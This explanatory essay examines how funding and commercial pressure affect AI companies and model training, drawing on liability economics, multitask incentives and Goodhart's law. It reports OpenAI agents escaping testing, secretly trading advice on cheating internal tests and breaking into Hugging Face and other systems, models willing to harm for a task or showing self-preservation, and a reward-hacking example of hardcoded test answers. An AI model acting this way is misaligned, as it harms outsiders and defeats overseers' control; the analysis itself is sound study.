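# How money can make AI and other outcomes worse: incentives, capital and misaligned objectives

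## How AI companies are funded, and what a misaligned objective is

Commercial pressure is the influence that an organisation's need for revenue, funding or a higher valuation has on its decisions. Every business faces it, but it has drawn particular attention in artificial intelligence because a few companies are spending very large sums of other people's money to build systems that their own leaders describe as dangerous. The best known of these frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI models of their time, are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. Critics, including some of the companies' own staff, worry that the money will push the companies, and through them the models, toward goals that nobody would have chosen. That worry combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

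### Why frontier AI needs outside money

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. This takes an enormous amount of calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-initiated survey of the science, estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It also estimates that assembling the chips, data and skilled labour for a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A training run can still fail, as Anthropic warns investors in a passage quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

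The spending continues after the model goes on sale, because each question a user asks needs more computing. In *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson contrasted this with web search, where one more query costs Google almost nothing. Staff are expensive too, but these companies employ few people for their size. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in the autumn of 2026.

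Sales have mostly lagged behind these costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). That year Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing alone and took in $4.6 billion. Their results have since diverged. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) put OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter at about $13.5 billion, against $567 million for Anthropic.

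AI companies need outside money for different reasons. OpenAI needs it to cover current losses. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, from which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the company had spent very little of what investors gave it. Anthropic needs more money for future purchases and leases, for which it has signed contracts worth roughly $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing.

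### Where the money comes from

The simplest source of funding is equity, the sale of shares in the company. The company never has to pay investors back. They gain only if the shares become more valuable, so they have a direct interest in growth. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with $1 billion in pledges from its founders, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give and added a for-profit arm, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. In the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each.

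An AI company can report a loss because its valuation has risen. This can happen when it has issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 million on a note that converts into 1% of a company worth $100 million. If the company's value rises to $500 million, the note is worth $5 million, and the company records the extra $4 million as a loss, although it has paid out no cash. Charges of this kind on notes and similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion that Anthropic reported losing in the first half of 2026, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026).

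Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, can be an AI company's investors, suppliers, resellers and competitors at the same time. Amazon has invested or promised about $33 billion to Anthropic, and Google has invested about $23 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude to their customers and offer models that compete with it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the six months to June 2026 came through the three companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Some of the borrowing is done by a separate firm, which was set up to take on debt, buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom backs that debt.

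A public share offering lets anyone with a brokerage account buy part of a company. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 and a private sale to six chip and cloud companies together raised $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its own offering to the first half of 2027.

Anthropic and OpenAI earn revenue differently. Most of Anthropic's comes from businesses that pay by the token, a small unit of text or code that a model reads or writes, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million pay, and it has begun to show advertisements to some of the others. Even if both companies want money equally, their incentives can differ, because businesses that pay by the token want finished work and advertisers want an audience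 that keeps coming back.

### How a model learns from feedback and scores

AI models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the errors in its output. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but is awkward to use, so developers turn it into a product through post-training. They may continue training it on chosen examples, such as a large set of medical scans. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's answers and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many answers, these small adjustments lastingly change how the model behaves.

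The training signal is the score or feedback that training pushes a model to increase. Bengio and colleagues describe two main kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the signal comes from people's judgments of the model's answers. Since nobody can read millions of answers, developers commonly train a second model to predict what human judges would prefer, and that model does most of the scoring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, which works for mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong.

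Training adjusts a model based only on the score its outputs receive. Suppose developers want a model to write correct programs and score each program by running ten tests. One program solves the problem properly except for a small mistake, and passes nine. Another makes no attempt to solve the problem and just prints the expected answer to each test from a stored list. It passes all ten, so training makes programs like it more likely. The test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that people value but find hard to measure, and in this case the worse program gets the higher score. Human feedback has the same weakness, because a judge can prefer a convincing wrong answer to a correct one.

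### Two senses of a misaligned objective

A misaligned objective is a goal that differs from the intended one. The term applies to both organisations and AI models, and people often switch between the two meanings when arguing about money and AI.

An organisation has a misaligned objective when it pursues something other than the public good, or something other than its own stated mission. People disagree about what the public good requires, so it is hard to settle whether an organisation has failed to serve it. A stated mission is easier to check, but the company wrote it and may have worded it loosely. Anthropic's mission is unusually explicit. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, gives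 that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...". In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible." His remark is testimony that the pressure exists, but it does not establish that the company gave in to it.

A model has a misaligned objective when it pursues something other than what its makers intended. "Pursues" is shorthand, because developers cannot read a goal directly from a model and must infer one from what it does across many situations. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had proved willing to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The same article describes unintended behavior by OpenAI agents, which are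 models that carry out long tasks on their own. In July, the agents escaped a test environment and used a hidden message board to trade advice about cheating on the company's internal tests. Anthropic's filing also warns investors that models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors", according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

Either kind of misalignment can occur without the other. A company might want people to spend as many hours as possible with its chatbot and train one that achieves this. The model does what its makers intended, so if those hours don't benefit people, the fault lies in the company's goal. A well-intentioned charity, however, could end up with a model that cheats if it used the ten-test score described above.

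### From money to a model's behaviour

The claim that money makes AI models worse needs a way for money to reach the model. It has four links:

1. Money changes what an organisation is rewarded for.
2. The new rewards change the organisation's decisions.
3. Those decisions change the training signal.
4. The changed signal changes the model's behaviour.

The first half of this chain is not specific to AI, and a medical clinic shows it more clearly. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients a year for back pain on a fixed annual budget. An injection costs the clinic $100 to give, and its doctors give 200 a year, to the patients who stand to benefit. The insurer then replaces the budget with a payment of $250 per injection. Each extra injection used to cost the clinic $100 and now earns it $150, so the reward has changed before any doctor has done anything differently. If the doctors' decisions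 then change too, and they give 500 injections, the clinic makes $45,000 a year more than if they had stayed at 200, and 300 patients get an injection for no medical reason. The change in reward doesn't have to change decisions, because the doctors may hold to their judgment or the insurer may audit them. The fixed budget also gave the clinic a financial reason to give too few injections, so returning to it would not remove the influence of money.

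A funding contract can change what an AI company is rewarded for. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets; Hindustan Times gave the conditional sum as $20 billion. Under terms like these, a company that has a slow year could lose funding as well as sales. However, Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, so the public shareholders cannot outvote them. This weakens financial pressure from outside investors but does less to reduce the financial incentives of founders and employees, who own shares too.

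Financial pressure can then affect a company's decisions, most obviously when to release a model. Anthropic has to judge when it has tested a model enough to launch it. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reported that the company acknowledged in its filing that balancing safety against commercial aims is difficult. Amodei has said that if the company sat on the sidelines, it would lose and cease to exist. Even so, companies under similar pressure choose differently. When OpenAI put advertisements into ChatGPT, Anthropic attacked the move in a Super Bowl commercial. Anthropic may have been freer to do this because its money comes mainly from businesses.

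Many business decisions, such as raising prices or adding an advertising slot beside the chat window, don't change the training signal, but some do. Anthropic, for example, concentrated early on training its models for coding, and Daily Sabah credits that choice with bringing in its business customers. That commercial choice shaped what the model learned and gave customers a better tool. The fear is that a company that depends on users' approval will therefore train its models on that approval, which can produce sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or good for them.

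A training signal chosen for bad reasons may have little effect on a model's behaviour, and even a carefully chosen one may teach the model something unwanted, as the ten tests did.

Because the links can fail separately, evidence for one is only weak evidence for the whole chain. If, for illustration, each of the four had an independent 70% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 24% of the time. Proof of commercial pressure is therefore not proof of a misaligned model. Harm can also happen without the full chain. A company that releases a model before it has finished testing can hurt people without altering the training signal, and training on a flawed score can misalign a model even in a laboratory that has never had an investor.

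Money also does good by paying for testers who attack a model before release, systems that monitor it afterwards, and products that people find useful. OpenAI's original $1 billion in pledges would have covered about eleven days of its spending in 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises Amodei's argument that the pursuit of profit also encourages safety, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. This is a claim about market discipline, meaning pressure toward safer conduct from customers, investors, insurers or prices. Amodei has an interest in this being true, but the reasoning is sound for faults that harm the customer. A business that buys a coding model will notice when the model deletes its files and can switch to another supplier, but it is much less likely to notice a fault that harms somebody else.

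## Harm that the company causing it does not pay for

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who are not party to it. The standard example is a factory whose smoke makes its neighbours ill. The owner pays for coal and labour but not for the neighbours' medicine, so the factory produces too much, even if nobody there is malicious. The same could happen in AI if companies take risks because other people would bear most of the damage.

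### Customers and strangers

Danger to a paying customer is a different problem, because customers can take it into account when they decide what to pay. Suppose a power saw has a 1% chance of causing its buyer $1,000 of harm, and a $6 guard would prevent it. The expected harm is $10, so a buyer who understands the risk will pay up to $10 more for a saw with the guard. The manufacturer adds the guard and gains up to $4 per saw. A buyer who doesn't understand the risk won't pay extra, but better information would fix that.

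Now suppose the saw throws splinters at passers-by instead. A buyer can know all about the splinters and still have no selfish reason to pay for the guard. The legal economist Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, explains that firms selling to fully informed customers have the right incentive to reduce risk even without the threat of a lawsuit, but firms that endanger strangers do not. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes the same distinction for AI accidents. A user harmed by following a chatbot's bad advice has had a product accident, whereas an author whose copyrighted text a model reproduces may never have used the model.

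A court can make the manufacturer pay damages for the stranger's injury. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for any harm it causes, so the $6 guard again saves it $10. Courts more often apply the negligence rule, under which the manufacturer pays only if it took less care than it should have. That rule also gives it a reason to fit the guard. But a manufacturer that has taken due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so those accidents give it no reason to sell fewer saws.

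This gap matters for AI because, as Shavell points out, it extends to conduct that courts find hard to judge, such as research and development. Suppose an experiment is worth $8 million to an AI laboratory and, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $10 million, so on average the experiment does more harm than good, but a laboratory that expects a court to find it careful will run it anyway.

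### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

Liability also stops working once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses "judgment-proof" injurers, meaning those who cannot pay in full what a court finds they owe. Suppose a firm's activity has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 in damage, and a precaution costing 50 would remove the risk. The precaution would save society an expected 100. But the firm has only 300 to lose, so after an accident it would pay 300 and the victims would go without the other 700. The precaution therefore saves the firm only 10% of 300, or 30. That is less than the precaution costs, so the firm skips it.

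The firm would pay for the precaution if it had more than 500 to lose, so liability can work even if the firm doesn't have the full 1,000. Future profits can count towards that sum. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which bankruptcy also costs the owners the firm's future profits. If those are worth 400, the firm in the example has 700 to lose and takes the precaution. In the same model, however, a firm that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from a lawsuit becomes less careful, because spending on safety makes failure more likely.

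The firm has little reason to insure itself against the whole risk, because a fair premium would be 100, and 70 of that would cover damage that the firm would never have paid for itself. A law could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution, it will cut the premium from 100 to nothing when the firm does so, and the firm will spend 50 on the precaution. If the insurer can't check, the firm pays 100 either way and loses even the weak incentive it had before. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance can make firms less careful when insurers cannot observe their behaviour.

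Lawmakers can instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) acknowledges in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this shuts out some firms that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant might easily afford the $100,000 of harm it causes on average but not have the $2 million that its worst accident would cost. Other options are to make a parent company liable, to prosecute managers, or to regulate safety directly.

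How much this problem affects frontier AI companies depends on the size of the accident. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout estimated that a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, would not bankrupt Google or Microsoft but plausibly would bankrupt several start-ups, possibly including Anthropic. By June 2026, however, Anthropic's cash reserves could have paid such a judgment six times over. Its shareholders have even more to lose, because investors valued the company at roughly $2 trillion when it went public, mostly for profits that it has yet to earn and that a ruinous accident could destroy.

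For the largest companies, the problem is serious mainly when the damage runs into the trillions. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, such as a pandemic that somebody started with a model's help, costs the world $100 billion on average. Shareholders with $2 trillion at stake would count only $20 billion of that.

Trout doubted even in 2025 that a shortage of assets was the main problem. Trout guessed that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is an intuition rather than a finding, but it is a reason not to treat the judgment-proof problem as the whole explanation.

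### Safety spending along the AI supply chain

Many people use AI models through another company's product, and that company may lose business when the model misbehaves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out who then pays for safety. In one of Tsoy's examples, several competing travel agencies answer customers with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The AI company that provides the underlying model, called the upstream provider, loses nothing directly. The companies move in this order:

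1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer, for example by training it on more safety data.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own use.
4. The agencies compete by deciding how much to sell.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking business from its rivals. It doesn't count its rivals' losses when deciding how much to spend on safety, so competing agencies spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit. In a rough calculation using Tsoy's formulas, five agencies offer services with a similarity of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For every dollar that one agency gains from cutting its accident costs, its rivals together lose about 57 cents.

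That result favours competition, but industry profit is a low standard because it leaves out any harm to the public that the firms don't pay for. When there are few agencies, adding another can also lower the overall level of safety, because each extra rival reduces the profit that an agency can earn from a safer chatbot. With many agencies, the level rises again because the provider's safety work benefits more paying customers.

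The provider may spend too little because it has to share the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost it $1 million and save each of five agencies $300,000, or $1.5 million in all. If the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it recovers only half the savings, $750,000, through higher fees, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would all be better off if they helped pay for the training, but each negotiates alone, and only after the provider has decided whether to do it. In Tsoy's model, per-token fees, which most of Anthropic's business customers pay, weaken the provider's incentive further.

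If a law only shifts some of the agencies' existing liability for accidents to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and spends the same on safety as before. New liability, on top of what the agencies already bear, increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added cost mainly reduces the profits that would have paid for safety.

Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors that become rarer as companies train on more safety data, and leaves out catastrophic risk. In Tsoy's economic model, an accident gives companies a reason to spend on safety only if some firm in the chain pays for it. The analysis therefore cannot account for damage that an AI system does during testing, before any customer has bought it.

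### The break-in at Hugging Face

Trout's 2025 list of possible AI accidents includes a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach its servers, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). About 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days.

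Hugging Face had not bought the models that attacked it, so it couldn't have demanded a lower price for the risk or switched to another supplier. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or entered code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that not all of these were attacks on outsiders.

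The victim of a break-in bears the first costs, because it has to find the intruders, shut them out and work out what they took. California argues that everyone with a computer on the internet may now also have to spend more on protection against AI companies' experiments. OpenAI has also taken on some costs by promising more isolated test environments and much more spending on stopping misbehaving models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

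California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms a whole community. On unfair competition, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and that it let agents enter other people's systems. On public nuisance, the state alleges that the attack was foreseeable. It says OpenAI had removed protections from models that it knew could carry out cyberattacks, and in the preceding weeks had missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

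The fines California seeks could be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities, they would owe $400,000 in total, about what OpenAI spent every six minutes in 2025. But a court could count many more violations. It could also make OpenAI give up any profit from the alleged misconduct, though that may be hard to calculate for a company that loses money.

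Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments. This may be the suit's most important demand, because a court order would require these precautions even if they cost OpenAI more than they saved it.

Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If he is right, the incident is a clear case of commercial pressure harming strangers. No court has ruled on his claim, and OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That reply weakens the charge against OpenAI's own culture, but commercial pressure could still be the cause, because all the laboratories face it.

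The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access, which is a stronger reason for doubt. OpenAI had a clear financial reason to prevent that and still failed, so at least part of the explanation may be that it misjudged what its models could do.

### When safety is profitable

The opposing view is that a company will protect strangers, even if it doesn't care about them, as long as harming them is expensive. Business customers are one source of that expense, because they are slow to use unreliable models for high-stakes work such as core banking. A company that stopped its models from making things up would therefore win a great deal of business. Trout adds that AI developers can hardly sell to large companies without general liability and cyber insurance. Insurers can also improve safety themselves. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute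 that rates how well cars protect people in crashes and develops safer designs.

Legal pressure can also change products. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, added protections for teenagers after families sued it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, restricted sexualised images of real people after regulators took action. The timing is consistent with legal pressure causing these changes, but both companies were also getting terrible publicity, which may have contributed.

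Some companies have even acted before anyone was hurt. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The victims of such a weapon would mostly be people with no connection to the company, so a company that cared only about its sales would have had little reason to add the safeguards. Conviction, reputation and fear of regulation could all explain the decision. A company therefore won't necessarily ignore an externality, though it is harder to say whether these safeguards were enough.

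These pressures are strongest when people can see the harm, trace it to a company, and sue or leave. When a chatbot harms a teenager, the family usually knows which chatbot it was. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes suits on behalf of teenagers and adults that allege OpenAI released a model too early despite internal warnings. By November 2026, at least eight states had sued the company over harm from ChatGPT. Suing an executive as well is one way around the limit on what a company can lose. Florida's suit names Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

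OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. Even if the lawsuits lead to more protections, those will come only after people were hurt.

The link between a model and a harm is harder to prove when the harm also depends on another person's decision. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school. The province alleges that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. A court has to decide how much of the harm a report would have prevented.

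Often nobody can identify the source of the harm. If victims trace only one in four harmful acts to the company responsible, courts would have to award four times the damage for the company to face the full cost on average. Harm spread thinly across many people also goes unpaid for. A company that costs ten million people $20 each has done $200 million of damage, yet none of them would hire a lawyer over $20. Lawsuits are expensive even when they succeed. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of many people, but they too have to learn of the harm first.

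Insurance covers the largest accidents least well. Existing policies probably cover most of the small AI accidents seen so far, according to Trout, although insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure and warlike acts, and cap what they pay for any single claim. Customers also give developers little reason to prevent catastrophes, because a developer can't show buyers that it has made a rare catastrophe rarer, and a catastrophe would hurt its rivals as well.

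Trout would therefore require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes with a specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly. Trout has an interest in the idea, as an employee of a company that insures AI, but the reasoning follows from the judgment-proof problem, because premiums would make developers pay for the risk in advance. However, insurers would have to tell careful laboratories from careless ones, which could be hard. In July 2026, by California's account, even OpenAI did not know for days that its agents were attacking another company.

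## Paying for what can be measured

Managers at an AI laboratory struggle to tell how careful their staff are, just as an insurer would struggle to tell how careful the laboratory is. They can easily count models released, revenue earned and tests completed, but have much more difficulty judging how well somebody looked for problems nobody had thought of. If pay, promotion or funding depends on what managers can count, people have a reason to neglect the rest. Economists call this the multitask problem. Unlike an externality, which harms outsiders, it can harm the organisation that offers the reward.

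### A bonus on one of two tasks

Suppose a tester at an AI company has 10 units of effort to divide between speed and care, and the value of the work is speed multiplied by care. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the company pays a bonus for speed and the tester shifts to 9 units of speed and 1 of care, the value falls to 9 × 1 = 9, so the company pays more for worse work. The bonus might also make the tester work harder, but the extra effort may not make up for the lost care. With 12 units of speed and 2 of care, the value is 24, still less than the original 25.

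In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) take their main example from a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop encouraging whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

The opponents can be right even if teachers respond strongly to money. In the simplest version of the model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance, and a worker divides effort between a measured task and an equally tiring unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the job is worthless if the worker ignores the unmeasured task completely, and that people will do some work without a bonus because they don't dislike all of it.

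With no bonus, the worker has no reason to favour either task and will divide the effort as the employer asks. Any bonus, however small, pays only for effort on the measured task, so the worker puts everything into that task and the job is worthless. Penalising measured output would make the worker drop the measured task instead, so the best bonus is zero. Earlier theories had explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of risk, since a bonus depends partly on luck, but this result holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

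The tasks don't usually compete so completely. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the more general formula reduces to

best bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose a unit of speed is worth $100 and a unit of care $150. If each extra unit of speed costs half a unit of care, the best bonus is $25 per unit of speed. If it costs a whole unit of care, the formula gives minus $50, so the employer should discourage speed. If the tasks help each other, k is negative and the bonus should be more than $100.

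Better measurement can make bonuses safe again. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that contracts for home improvements rarely reward the builder for finishing on time, even though delays are common and unpleasant. Contracts for commercial buildings often do, which they attribute to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality. Employers can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to someone who earns a bonus and the rest to someone on a fixed wage. An AI company could do this by having people whose pay doesn't depend on the release date decide whether a model is safe. That only works if those people have the power to delay a release.

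Staff who believe in a mission fit the model well, because they are the most likely to work on the unmeasured task without a bonus. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis of 40 years of research, found that people's own interest in a task better predicted the quality of their work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. But that interest mattered less to performance when incentives were tied directly to performance. A company therefore can't assume that its employees' sense of mission will cancel out the effect of a large bonus for speed.

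Fixed pay has limits too. A company may abolish bonuses and still promote the people who ship products fastest. The company itself can't earn a fixed wage, because its revenue works like a bonus for whatever its customers can see.

Giving people a stake in the long term is another way to balance the rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe fast-food chains in which franchisees, who run their own restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. Because franchisees also own the restaurant's future value, strong rewards for selling burgers today are less likely to make them neglect it. Shares could do the same for the founders and staff of an AI company, as long as buyers can tell whether the company has been careful.

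### Contracts that leave quality out

Quality can also suffer when nobody's effort is limited. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should pay a private company to do so. The paper assumes that the contract cannot specify everything that matters. For example, it might be possible to specify how many guards the prison must have, but not how good they must be. The prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

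Suppose a prison manager could make three successive cuts, each taking $20,000 worth of work to devise. A private owner-manager keeps the savings, while prisoners and the public bear the loss of quality.

| Cut | Saving | Loss of quality | Owner's gain after the work | Overall gain after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Second | $60,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
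| Third | $40,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |

The owner makes all three cuts, although the third does more harm than good. A public employee would need the government's approval for each cut, and in the model could bargain for at most half of what remains of the saving after subtracting the loss of quality. That is $35,000 for the first cut and $15,000 for the second, so the employee stops after one. Private ownership, with three cuts, and public ownership, with one, each produce $50,000. Two cuts would be best, producing $60,000.

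Private owners also have at least as strong a reason to improve quality as public employees, who get less of the benefit if the government can easily replace them. Hart and colleagues therefore conclude that private ownership always lowers costs but may make quality either better or worse. Private ownership is most dangerous when cutting costs does a lot of damage that the contract can't prevent. Nursing homes bought by private equity firms are one place to look for such damage.

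Competition can fix the problem if customers can judge quality. If the third cut made customers pay $30,000 less, the owner would lose $10,000 overall and wouldn't make it. Repeated dealings can also help, because a contractor who cuts too far may not get the next contract. Both remedies depend on the buyer noticing the loss in time. Hart and colleagues think customers can judge most goods and plausibly schools, but probably not health care. An AI company's customers can't easily judge its precautions against rare dangers either.

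When buyers can't judge quality, an organisation can promise not to profit from cutting it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that this is a main reason nonprofits exist. A nonprofit can earn a surplus but can't pay it out to the people who control it, so those people gain less by cheating customers or donors. The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer later showed that even a selfish founder might choose nonprofit status, because people will pay more to an organisation they trust.

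In their model, the people in charge can still turn a surplus into perks such as comfortable offices, but these are worth less to them than cash. Suppose the prison's manager values a dollar of perks at 40 cents. The third cut then brings only $16,000 of benefit for $20,000 of work, so the manager stops after two cuts, which is the best outcome. But if perks are worth only 10 cents on the dollar, the manager won't make even the first cut. Nonprofit status weakens the incentive to cut costs, whether or not the cuts are harmful.

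The promise also depends on the rules that stop the founders from changing their minds. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. A nonprofit can still have a multitask problem. If donors judge a laboratory by how many papers it publishes, its staff have a reason to neglect work that doesn't lead to papers.

### Goodhart's law

A measure can mislead even an honest organisation that owns everything and has no staff to motivate. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually state Goodhart's law as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

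*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In each, someone relies on a proxy for their goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error and affects every imperfect measure. If the proxy equals the goal plus some luck, selecting the highest scorers also selects for luck. For example, if teachers' skill and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a class score 20 points above average reflects, on average, 10 points of skill and 10 of luck. A school that hires by score still gets good teachers, but they are not as good as their scores suggest.

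In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. Pupils who study for two hours a night may learn more than those who study for one, but that doesn't mean they would learn even more by studying for ten. Sometimes the formula used to describe the relationship was too simple to cover the whole range. In other cases the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when the wind becomes too strong for a gauge to read correctly.

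Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Informative answers may be longer and better, so a program that scores answers may learn to reward length. Training a model on those scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Training on users' ratings could go wrong in the same way.

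Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that in 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, which may be a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had started to breed them. Money matters most directly in the adversarial variant, because a larger reward makes it worth putting more effort into getting around the measure.

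The harm from random errors in a measure depends on how large the biggest errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares different kinds of error in a model where the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare, and a higher score is still a good sign, though a less reliable one. If very large errors are more common than very large differences in the goal itself, the highest scores come mainly from error, and among them a higher score can even go with a worse result. A company may therefore do well using a flawed measure to pick the best of ten options but badly using it to pick the best of a billion.

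### Optimising an incomplete proxy

AI designers face a problem much like the employer's, because they can rarely put everything that matters into the score they write for a system to maximise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this difficulty to Holmstrom and Milgrom's work. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that a system may do no good overall even if it improves most of the things that matter.

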